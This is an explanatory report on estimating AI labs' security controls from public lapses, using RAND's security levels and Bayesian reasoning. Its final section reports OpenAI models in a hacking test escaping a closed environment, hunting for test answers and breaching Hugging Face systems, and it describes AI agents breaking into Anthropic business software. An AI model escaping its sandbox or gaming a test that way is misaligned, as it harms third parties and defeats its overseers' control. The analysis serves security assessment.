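# Judging an AI Lab's Internal Security Controls From Publicly Visible Lapses

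## What an outsider is trying to find out

An AI lab's internal security controls are the rules, tools and routines that keep people from stealing its models and research, or catch them when they try. Labs keep most of the details private, with some reason, since a full description would help an attacker. Outsiders still have to judge how well the controls work. A regulator may need to know whether a company can safely hold a model that is good at finding software flaws. An investor is buying a share of assets that a thief could copy, and a customer is handing over confidential data. A researcher who studies AI misuse needs to estimate how likely theft is.

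A lapse is an event in which a security control failed or was missing, whether or not harm followed. Outsiders cannot test a lab's controls, but they can see some of its lapses and read what the lab and others publish. They use this evidence to try to estimate control strength, which is how reliably the lab's controls stop or catch a particular kind of attacker.

### Model weights and insiders

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to set out how a lab could protect them. RAND chose the weights because they concentrate the expensive data, computing power and research that go into a model. It cites a reported training cost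 of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which a thief who has the weights would have to pay. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

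A lab cannot recall leaked weights once other people have copied them, whereas a company that loses its customers' passwords can reset them. As examples of such leaks, RAND cites a Meta language model in 2023 and, as a more debatable case, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND ranks both among the leading models of their day.

Labs face threats from insiders as well as outside hackers. An insider is anyone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or is used by somebody else. Much of ordinary security (passwords, firewalls, software updates) exists to make it hard for hackers to get in, but insiders already have access. They may not know whom they are working for. RAND explains that a foreign intelligence service can pose as anybody and fit its story to the employee's convictions. For example, it can appeal for transparency to someone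 who finds the lab too secretive. A large part of insider risk comes from mistakes and carelessness rather than ill will.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a lab can stop. The table lists each attacker and the rough size of operation RAND has in mind.

| Level | Attacker the lab can stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
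| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with few resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
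| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The hedges in these definitions are easy to miss. A lab at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" such operations, and for SL5 RAND asks only that the claim be plausible. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, are working on a technical roadmap and standard for SL5.

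RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. A lab at SL2 has made no provision against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against, but it acknowledges that the defenses only partly overlap. A lab could therefore defend well against syndicates but poorly against its own staff, and a single SL number would not show the difference.

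For each level RAND also lists the measures that a lab would need at a minimum. At SL3, staff can no longer open or copy the weights directly. One option is to let them work on a server whose output leaves through a narrow channel, and RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy, and a version squeezed to a tenth of the size would still take 28. The SL3 list also includes these measures:

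- No more than 20 people have the ability to copy the weights.
- Two people must approve any change to sensitive code.
- The lab runs background checks on all employees, and screens those with access to the weights again every six months.
- Outside testers receive employee credentials, so that they can act the part of an insider.
- The security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the lab's headcount, whichever is larger.

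SL4 shifts trust from software to hardware. Physical limits on the cables cap the total data that can leave, changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review, and the security team grows to about 100 people. One SL5 option is a network with no outside connection, from which staff may remove at most 50 gigabytes a month.

These lists are weaker than the definitions. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A lab's report that it has every SL3 measure in place doesn't establish that those measures would stop an SL3 attacker, which is what an assessor cares about.

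The scale also shows why "secure" has no meaning until somebody names an attacker. The same lab can be safe from hobbyists, possibly vulnerable to a criminal gang and open to a foreign intelligence service. Each of RAND's attacker classes has all the abilities of the ones below it. If a lone hacker with a few thousand dollars reaches the weights, that counts against the lab at SL2 and every level above, whereas if a billion-dollar state operation reaches them, the lab may still be at SL4. The attacker's identity and resources therefore matter as much as what the attacker got.

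The classes change over time. Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will give less-resourced attackers more and more power, so a $10,000 budget may buy a stronger attack each year. The scale also covers only theft, and a lab that guards its weights well could still be easy to sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that no equivalent framework exists for tampering, such as poisoning the training data so that a model behaves badly on a hidden cue.

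### Three questions about theft

An assessor concerned with the theft of model weights needs to find out whether outsiders can reach the weights, whether an insider can take them, and whether the lab would notice. A single lapse can support a different answer to each question.

Two cases that RAND cites from outside AI show that a lapse may be evidence about only some of an organization's defenses. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years. That is evidence about how well LastPass kept out outsiders, but almost none about whether an employee could have taken the same data on purpose. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Her case is strong evidence of weak protection against insiders and poor detection, but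 not of how well those agencies kept out hackers. A single incident can also show both a weakness and a strength. If a lab dismisses an engineer because its monitoring flagged an attempt to copy weights within minutes, the engineer got further than anyone should, but the lab noticed very fast.

Many lapses have no bearing on any of this because they happen too far from the weights. When RAND asked experts to score methods of attack, it counted an attack as a success only if it moved the attacker closer to the weights. Running hostile code on a company laptop with no useful permissions did not count. An assessor can apply the same rule to lapses. Strong security in one area can also mislead an assessor, because the routes to the weights are often independent of one another. A lab with excellent network security can still lose its weights if it forgets a second copy on a badly guarded server.

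The value of a clean record as evidence also depends on whether the lab notices intrusions. A lab that has never reported a theft may have good controls, or it may have missed the thefts. RAND writes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data. This suggests that insiders often give warning signs, but the figure covers only people who were caught, and those who never were may well have given fewer.

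### Kinds of control, and how they fail

Auditors sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops the bad event, and a detective control finds it afterwards. In an example from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, a company protects its stock with security devices, which are preventive, and counts the stock at regular intervals, which is detective. McGraw Hill's textbook glossary *Key Terms* defines a corrective control as one that remedies the problems detective controls find.

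At an AI lab, the narrow output channel is a preventive control. Detective controls include an alarm on unusual data traffic and a decoy copy of the weights that alerts the security team when anyone opens it, though many of RAND's experts doubted that decoys work. Shutting down a hijacked account is a corrective control. Prevention matters most for weights, because correction can fix the vulnerability but cannot recover a stolen file, and detection helps mainly if it comes before the copying is finished. That is one reason the size of frontier models helps the defender, since larger files take longer to copy. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the congressional audit office for US federal agencies, also tells managers to give preventive controls priority.

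Any of these controls can fail through bad design or bad practice. The audit text *Control Deficiencies* defines a design failure as a necessary control that does not exist, or one that would not achieve its aim even if everyone followed it. A well-designed control can still fail in practice if people skip it, or if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or skill to carry it out. For example, a rule may require two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The design is at fault if the software has a button that lets one engineer force a change through, and the practice is at fault if colleagues approve each other's changes without reading them.

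An outsider who hears only that "an unauthorised change went through" cannot tell whether the control was badly designed or people failed to follow it. Anyone can exploit a design flaw until somebody rebuilds the control, whereas a failure of practice may be one reviewer's lapse or a habit across the whole company. A failure of practice can also point to a design flaw. RAND mentions the millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that went to Mali's .ml addresses instead. Each email was one person's slip, but a system that depends on nobody ever making that slip is badly designed, which is why RAND asks labs, in its SL3 list, to enforce rules through code wherever they can.

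Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditors of US listed companies, the severity of a flaw depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an accounting error, and on how large the error could be, even if no error actually occurred. Applied to AI labs, this means that a near miss counts, and that the phrase "no weights were accessed" does not settle how bad a lapse was. However, auditors must also consider whether another control would have caught the problem. RAND is stricter. It calls for at least two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and if one layer fails in testing, it treats the whole system as having failed. Outsiders seldom learn how many layers stood behind the one that failed, so they have little basis for counting the others in a lab's favour.

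### Secrets that leave without the weights

A lab also has research ideas to protect, and these leak by other routes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. By the figures it cites, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

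Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large, but some research insights fit into a few sentences, and they can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the study's expert workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which no cap on data traffic would prevent. They ranked human intelligence-gathering as the greatest threat and judged that even the weakest class of attacker could use several routes, including exposed passwords, former employees and talking staff into giving access. The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the part of the research that their work requires.

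They rate the protection of insights separately from that of weights, and note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. An assessor therefore can't safely infer one rating from the other. A leaked research plan shows that staff talk to outsiders or that documents leave the lab, but it is weak evidence that anyone could steal several terabytes of weights.

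### The visible signs

An assessor has these signs to work from:

- break-ins, leaks, and AI systems that get out of their test environments
- arrests, lawsuits and dismissals that involve insiders
- public warnings from current or former staff, and the security jobs that a lab advertises
- the lab's own incident notices and policies, and the reports that the law requires of it
- audit results and security certificates
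- security ratings by outside organisations

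## How much one lapse should change the estimate

A lapse counts against a lab only to the extent that labs with weak security controls have more such lapses than labs with strong ones. Forensic scientists face the same problem with a bullet or a bloodstain, which may have come from the suspect or from someone else, and many of them use Bayes' rule to handle it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule takes the odds that an assessor gave before the evidence and turns them into the odds to give afterwards. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* sets out the version for court cases. For a lab's controls it reads:

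odds of strong controls after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of strong controls before it

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if controls are strong, divided by its probability if they are weak. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that controls are strong, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Suppose an assessor thinks a lab's controls are equally likely to be strong or weak, so the odds are 1 to 1, and then sees evidence that is three times as probable if they are weak. The ratio is 1/3, so the odds of strong controls fall to 1 to 3, and their probability drops from 50% to 25%.

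The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a bullet that matches a gun with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the gun was one of 100,000 equally likely candidates, the odds that it fired the bullet are still about 1 to 10. Similarly, an assessor who starts from RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5 needs very strong evidence before believing that a particular lab has reached it.

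An assessor can also report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the reader. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* recommends this to expert witnesses because the starting odds depend on matters outside their expertise. It adds that the logic works with or without numbers. For a lapse, the assessor compares how often it would happen at a lab with good controls and at a lab with bad ones. "Good" and "bad" must be defined against a named attacker, as on the RAND scale.

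### What the public gets to see

Outsiders do not see a lab's lapses directly. They see the ones that the lab noticed and then chose, or had, to disclose:

self-reported lapses per year = lapses per year × detection rate × disclosure rate

Strong controls make lapses less frequent, but they include monitoring, so they also make each lapse more likely to be detected. They may make publication more likely too, if labs that investigate incidents properly are also more willing to publish them, though that isn't guaranteed. A lab with strong controls may therefore report either more or fewer lapses than a lab with weak ones.

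Statisticians call this the problem of under-reported counts. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) shows that reported counts alone cannot distinguish many events that are rarely reported from few events that are usually reported. The assumption that every event was reported always fits the data perfectly, and more years of counts don't help. The analyst needs outside information, such as a group of cases in which reporting is known to be complete.

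Hospital data show that raw incident counts can mislead badly. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) studied reports from 148 English hospital trusts and found practically no correlation (−0.01) between a trust's reporting rate and its mortality, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Reporting rates tended to be higher at trusts whose staff felt encouraged to report (0.26) and lower at trusts that punished the people involved in incidents (−0.18), but both correlations were weak, so culture explains only part of the variation. The paper also cites an earlier check of patients' case notes, which found that the national reporting system had caught only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. Howell and colleagues advise against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

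One way to estimate the detection rate is to look at incidents that more than one party found. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does this for problems that residents report to their city. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of later reports about it indicates how readily people report. Similarly, if outsiders find five lapses at a lab and the lab can show that it already knew about four of them, its detection rate is probably nearer 80% than 20%. However, five is a small sample, and outside researchers mostly find flaws in internet-facing systems, which may be the ones that a lab monitors best.

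### Two invented labs

The figures below are invented. They cover a weak lab and a strong lab, on the assumption that outsiders find one in ten lapses at each.

| | Weak lab | Strong lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses per year | 10 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Disclosure rate | 25% | 50% |
| Self-reported lapses per year | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Externally found lapses per year | 1.0 | 0.3 |

These are averages, and individual years will vary. If lapses happen independently and at a steady rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m lapses a year, the probability of exactly k is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718, so the probability of none is e⁻ᵐ. The probability of a year without self-reports is therefore e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.61, for the weak lab and e⁻¹·², or 0.30, for the strong lab. The other rows come from the same formula.

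| What outsiders see in a year | Probability if weak | Probability if strong | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-reported lapse | 0.61 | 0.30 | Weak, 2.0 to 1 |
| One self-reported lapse | 0.30 | 0.36 | Strong, 1.2 to 1 |
| Two self-reported lapses | 0.08 | 0.22 | Strong, 2.9 to 1 |
| No externally found lapse | 0.37 | 0.74 | Strong, 2.0 to 1 |
| One externally found lapse | 0.37 | 0.22 | Weak, 1.7 to 1 |
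| Two externally found lapses | 0.18 | 0.03 | Weak, 5.5 to 1 |

A lab looks worse if it reports no lapses itself, but better if outsiders find none. In this example the two effects cancel exactly. Each lab averages 1.5 visible lapses a year, so an assessor who only counts headlines can't tell which lab is which. If self-reports and outside discoveries are treated as independent, a year with neither is equally likely at both labs.

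One externally found lapse should lower an assessor's estimate that a lab's controls are strong from 50% to about 38%, a smaller change than most people would expect. A weak lab has such lapses 3.3 times as often as a strong one, so the lapse alone counts 3.3 to 1 against the lab. The absence of any others that year counts 2 to 1 in its favour, which leaves 1.7 to 1 against. An assessor who reacts on the day of the news, when little of the year has passed, should lower the estimate more than one who looks back in December.

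The Poisson assumption fails when lapses come in clusters. Three separate externally found lapses in a year would favour the hypothesis that the lab is weak by about 18 to 1. If all three came from one stolen password, they are much closer to a single lapse, and multiplying the three ratios would count the same failure three times.

### When the meaning of silence reverses

The first row of the table depends heavily on the disclosure rate, the figure outsiders know least about, because companies have many reasons to withhold incidents. The next table changes only how much the strong lab discloses.

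| Strong lab's disclosure rate | Its self-reports per year | Probability of none | A year without self-reports favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.30 | Weak, 2.0 to 1 |
| 35% | 0.84 | 0.43 | Weak, 1.4 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.55 | Weak, 1.1 to 1 |
| 21% | 0.5 | 0.61 | Neither |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.79 | Strong, 1.3 to 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | Strong, 1.6 to 1 |

The result reverses at about 21%. Below that, the strong lab publishes fewer lapses than the weak one, so silence is slight evidence of good security. When both labs disclose 25% of the lapses they notice, silence is almost no evidence either way, because the strong lab's better detection barely outweighs its smaller number of lapses.

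A lab's silence is evidence of weak controls only if strong labs disclose lapses so much more often than weak labs that they publish more of them despite having fewer. In this example, the weak lab has 3.3 times as many lapses, but the strong lab is eight times as likely to disclose each one (40% against 5%), so silence suggests weak controls. An assessor who doesn't know whether the disclosure ratio is closer to eight or two should give silence little weight. But a lab with a history of publishing small, unflattering incidents probably has a high disclosure rate, so if its reports suddenly stop, either its controls have improved or its disclosure policy has changed, and a published policy may make clear which.

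### Attacks, size and press attention

The invented labs differ only in their controls and their openness. Real labs also differ in their size, how many people attack them and how closely outsiders watch them, and each of these affects the number of visible lapses even if the controls are the same.

The number of attacks is the first thing to account for, because the strength of a lab's controls depends on how often they stop an attempt. Suppose the weak lab's ten lapses a year come from 100 serious attempts, and the strong lab's three come from another 100. If the strong lab then releases the world's best model and draws 400 attempts a year, it will have twelve lapses, more than the weak lab, even though its controls still stop 97% of attempts and the weak lab's stop 90%. Outsiders rarely know the number of attempts, but they can at least compare a lab with others whose models are about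 as valuable to a thief.

A larger lab has more laptops to lose and more people who can send a file to the wrong address. Dividing lapses by headcount therefore gives a fairer comparison of control quality, as long as such mistakes grow roughly in proportion to staff. But lapses per employee is the wrong measure of how likely the model weights are to be stolen. A thief needs only one way in, so a lab with ten times as many entry points has to guard each one better to be equally safe.

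The best evidence on how outside attention affects detection comes from accounting fraud. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors while reporters and investors looked for other scandals. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared frauds that began before the crisis at these clients and at other large companies. They had reason to think the two groups had been equally honest. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that three times as much fraud came to light at the former Andersen clients. The economists conclude that in normal times people detect only about a third of corporate frauds (95% range: 24% to 45%), and probably fewer, since even close scrutiny misses some.

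If scrutiny triples the share of lapses that outsiders find, from the worked example's 10% to 30%, a famous lab with strong controls will average 0.9 externally found lapses a year. That is almost as many as a weak lab that nobody watches closely, so an assessor can't distinguish the two by their counts. The right comparison is between a strong and a weak lab under the same scrutiny. A weak lab watched as closely as the famous one would average 3.0 externally found lapses a year, so a year with only one favours strong controls by nearly 2.5 to 1. At an obscure lab, where outsiders find perhaps 3% of lapses, one in a year favours weak controls by about 2.7 to 1.

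The threefold figure may not carry over to AI labs, because new auditors could read the companies' books, whereas journalists covering an AI lab have no such access. The direction is still likely to hold. An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a large part in exposing fraud, and that journalists gained much in reputation only from the large cases. A small lab's lapses are less likely to attract a reporter.

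### Why silence says little about rare thefts

The example concerns lapses that happen several times a year. Theft of a leading lab's weights by a foreign intelligence service would be much rarer, so a clean record is correspondingly weaker evidence about that risk.

Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how probable an event could be when it has not yet happened. If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest p still reasonably compatible with the record. For large n, the bound is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old dye was known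 to cause such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so the clean record doesn't show that the new dye is as safe as the old one.

For AI labs, a trial could be one lab operating for one year. Five clean years at one lab are too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 45% a year. Ten labs with three clean years each make 30 trials and give a bound of about 10% a year, if the labs are alike and the threat has stayed the same. The threat has probably grown, because the models have become more valuable.

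Those bounds also assume that a theft would have become public. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before applying the rule. The same question matters here because many of RAND's experts said that most top-level state attacks stay secret. If one theft in ten becomes public, the bound for all thefts is ten times the bound for visible ones, and 30 lab-years without a visible theft are compatible with an average of one theft per lab per year.

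Delays in discovering break-ins weaken the record further. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the security firm's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT staff. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies keep their access logs for only 90 days. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered.

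Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year a state has a 10% chance of stealing a weak lab's weights and a 1% chance of stealing a strong lab's, and that one theft in ten becomes public. The probability of a year with no publicly known theft is then 0.990 for the weak lab and 0.999 for the strong one. Ten such years raise the odds that a lab is strong by a factor of less than 1.1.

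With so little evidence, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials with no event, the 95% bound can range from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of several standard "know-nothing" assumptions the analyst picks. They recommend basing the starting estimate on what is known, which for labs would mean the record of comparable targets.

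Padding an estimate to be on the safe side can make an assessor too lenient toward a weak lab. If an assessor cautiously assumed that even strong labs have 0.8 externally found lapses a year, instead of the 0.3 in the example, one such lapse would be about equally likely at a strong lab and a weak one. The lapse would then be almost no evidence that the lab is weak.

### What to record about a lapse

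So far every lapse has counted the same, but an assessor can often learn more from the details of a lapse than from the fact that it happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) shows how to use these details. The board, set up by the US government to investigate major cyber incidents, examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials. It concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft briefed the board extensively, but many of the facts behind this conclusion are of a kind that outsiders can sometimes learn. An assessor should record who found the lapse, how long it ran, what it reached, how many controls failed, whether it recurred, and what the lab fixed.

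Who finds a lapse matters because it is evidence of how well the lab detects its own lapses. In the worked example, outsiders found two-thirds of the weak lab's visible lapses but only a fifth of the strong lab's. The board faulted Microsoft because a customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion first. Similarly, under the PCAOB's audit standard, a significant error is a sign of a material weakness if the auditor finds it and the company's own controls would have missed it. Mandiant's figures are a reason for some caution about this inference, since in 48% of its 2025 investigations the victim first heard from an outsider or the attackers.

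How long an intrusion goes undetected can be stronger evidence than the lapse that allowed it. Suppose a strong lab has a 50% chance of noticing an intruder in any given week and a weak lab has a 10% chance. Six weeks without detection, the minimum time the Microsoft hackers had access to some mailboxes, would favour weak controls by 34 to 1. Against a very stealthy attacker, the strong lab's weekly chance might be only 15%. If the weak lab's chance stayed at 10%, the same six weeks would favour weak controls by only 1.4 to 1. The assessor therefore also needs to record who the attacker was.

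To record a lapse's reach, the assessor should write down both what the intruder took and what they could have taken. In the Microsoft breach, the hackers read mail at 22 organisations, but the key they had, combined with another flaw, could have opened almost any account on Microsoft's email service. For an AI lab, the entry should also say how close the intruder got to the model weights.

Several failed controls are stronger evidence of weak security than one. If any given control fails 10% of the time at a strong lab and 40% of the time at a weak one, a single failure favours weak controls by 4 to 1, and three independent failures by 64 to 1. Microsoft, for example, had not retired the stolen key in 2021 as planned, its business email accepted a key meant for consumer accounts, and its monitoring missed the forged logins. Failures with a common cause are weaker evidence than the multiplied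 odds suggest. To judge whether a strong organisation would have failed in the same way, the board asked other large cloud companies about their practices and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked.

Repeat lapses are worth recording with their dates and causes. If a lab says it has fixed a problem and a second lapse follows from the same cause, that is evidence that the fix failed. A second lapse from a different cause points to a wider weakness. For example, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion also cited a separate break-in at Microsoft by another state's hackers, which the company disclosed in January 2024.

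How much an old lapse should affect the current estimate depends on whether the lab has fixed its cause. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who has tested a new control over a long enough period need not test the one it replaced to judge the company's current controls. Outsiders can seldom test a lab's controls, but they can check whether the lab has explained the cause of the lapse. Microsoft required its investigators to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that the company would detect it if it did. It pursued 46 hypotheses, but when the board reported, it still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. It had also left a mistaken account of the cause on its website for months after acknowledging the error to the board. When a lab announces a fix but cannot explain what went wrong, the assessor should still treat the original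 lapse as current evidence.

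## Break-ins, leaks and escaped test systems

Most publicly known security lapses at AI labs happened in business software or on test machines, away from the servers that store model weights. A lab may protect these systems with different controls and teams, so a failure in one is only indirect evidence about the others. The strength of that evidence depends on the details of each incident, and many of those details are public for the incidents of 2026.

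### Break-ins to business systems

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and, they believed, was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

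OpenAI's leaders knew about the break-in for more than a year before the public did, which is direct evidence that the company did not disclose every lapse it noticed, at least in those years. The break-in tells us more about how well OpenAI protected its research ideas than about how well it protected its model weights. If the hacker was one person with modest means, that protection of ideas failed against an attacker at the lower end of RAND's scale. But that description came from OpenAI, and the company has not said publicly how long the hacker had access. The lapse is also nearly four years old, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's controls today.

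Anthropic's business systems had a similar break-in in 2026, this time by researchers who had permission to look for flaws under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding them. The researchers were from Cathedral, a months-old security startup whose four founders used to work for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. On 26 October the Washington Post reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays the main claim that Cathedral's AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps alone) took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. These routes went through business software from outside suppliers.

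Anthropic confirmed the core of this. It acknowledged that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records, but said that it had not reached users' conversations, source code or weights. It added that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The company also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

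Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to the US government, and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had customers to reassure. The facts they agree on are therefore the safest to use. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, Stamos thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though every company finds this hard.

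It is less clear who noticed first. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access "the same day". That could mean the day monitoring flagged the activity, in which case Anthropic caught a fast intruder within hours, or the day Cathedral reported it, in which case staff may not have acted on the earlier alert. Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed activity is mild evidence of good logs, because the company could hardly make that complaint without records of what Cathedral left out.

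This break-in is weak evidence in either direction about the security of Anthropic's model weights. Several days of failed direct attempts count slightly in Anthropic's favour, but nobody has said that Cathedral was trying to reach the weights. Cathedral also stopped by choice, so its agents might have been able to go further. The lapse matters more for other routes, because salaries and job offers would help a foreign service choose employees to recruit, and Slack messages about advanced models may contain research ideas. Cathedral's effort of several days falls within RAND's budget for an SL2 attacker, so at least the business systems were open to attackers of that class.

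### Use of a restricted model through a contractor

People who gain unauthorized use of a model do not necessarily have its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that only a small number of companies were to test it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person.

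One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped the group find the model. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

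RAND's scale does not cover this kind of lapse. The group sent requests to a copy that Anthropic could switch off, so the case is poor evidence about how Anthropic stores its weights. It is better evidence about Anthropic's access restrictions and monitoring. Anthropic had promised to keep the model from the public because of the danger, and the restriction failed on the first day. A journalist's source, not Anthropic's monitoring, revealed the failure after two weeks of regular use. Requests from a contractor's account may look legitimate, which makes them harder to spot, but the same is true of requests from any insider.

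### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, an AI lab's own model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a weekend intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company's own monitoring caught. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. At the time of the disclosure, the company had gone to law enforcement but did not know whose system had attacked it.

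Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment meant to be closed to the internet. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

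The same report gives an unusually full record of the warnings that OpenAI received.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The internet, from a training environment | A team saw forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Administrator rights on an internal software server | Monitoring raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
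| 4–5 July | The server crashed under their traffic | A second alert led responders to the compromise, and they took the server offline |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–9 July | The internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected it |
| 19–20 July | Administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to link them to Hugging Face |

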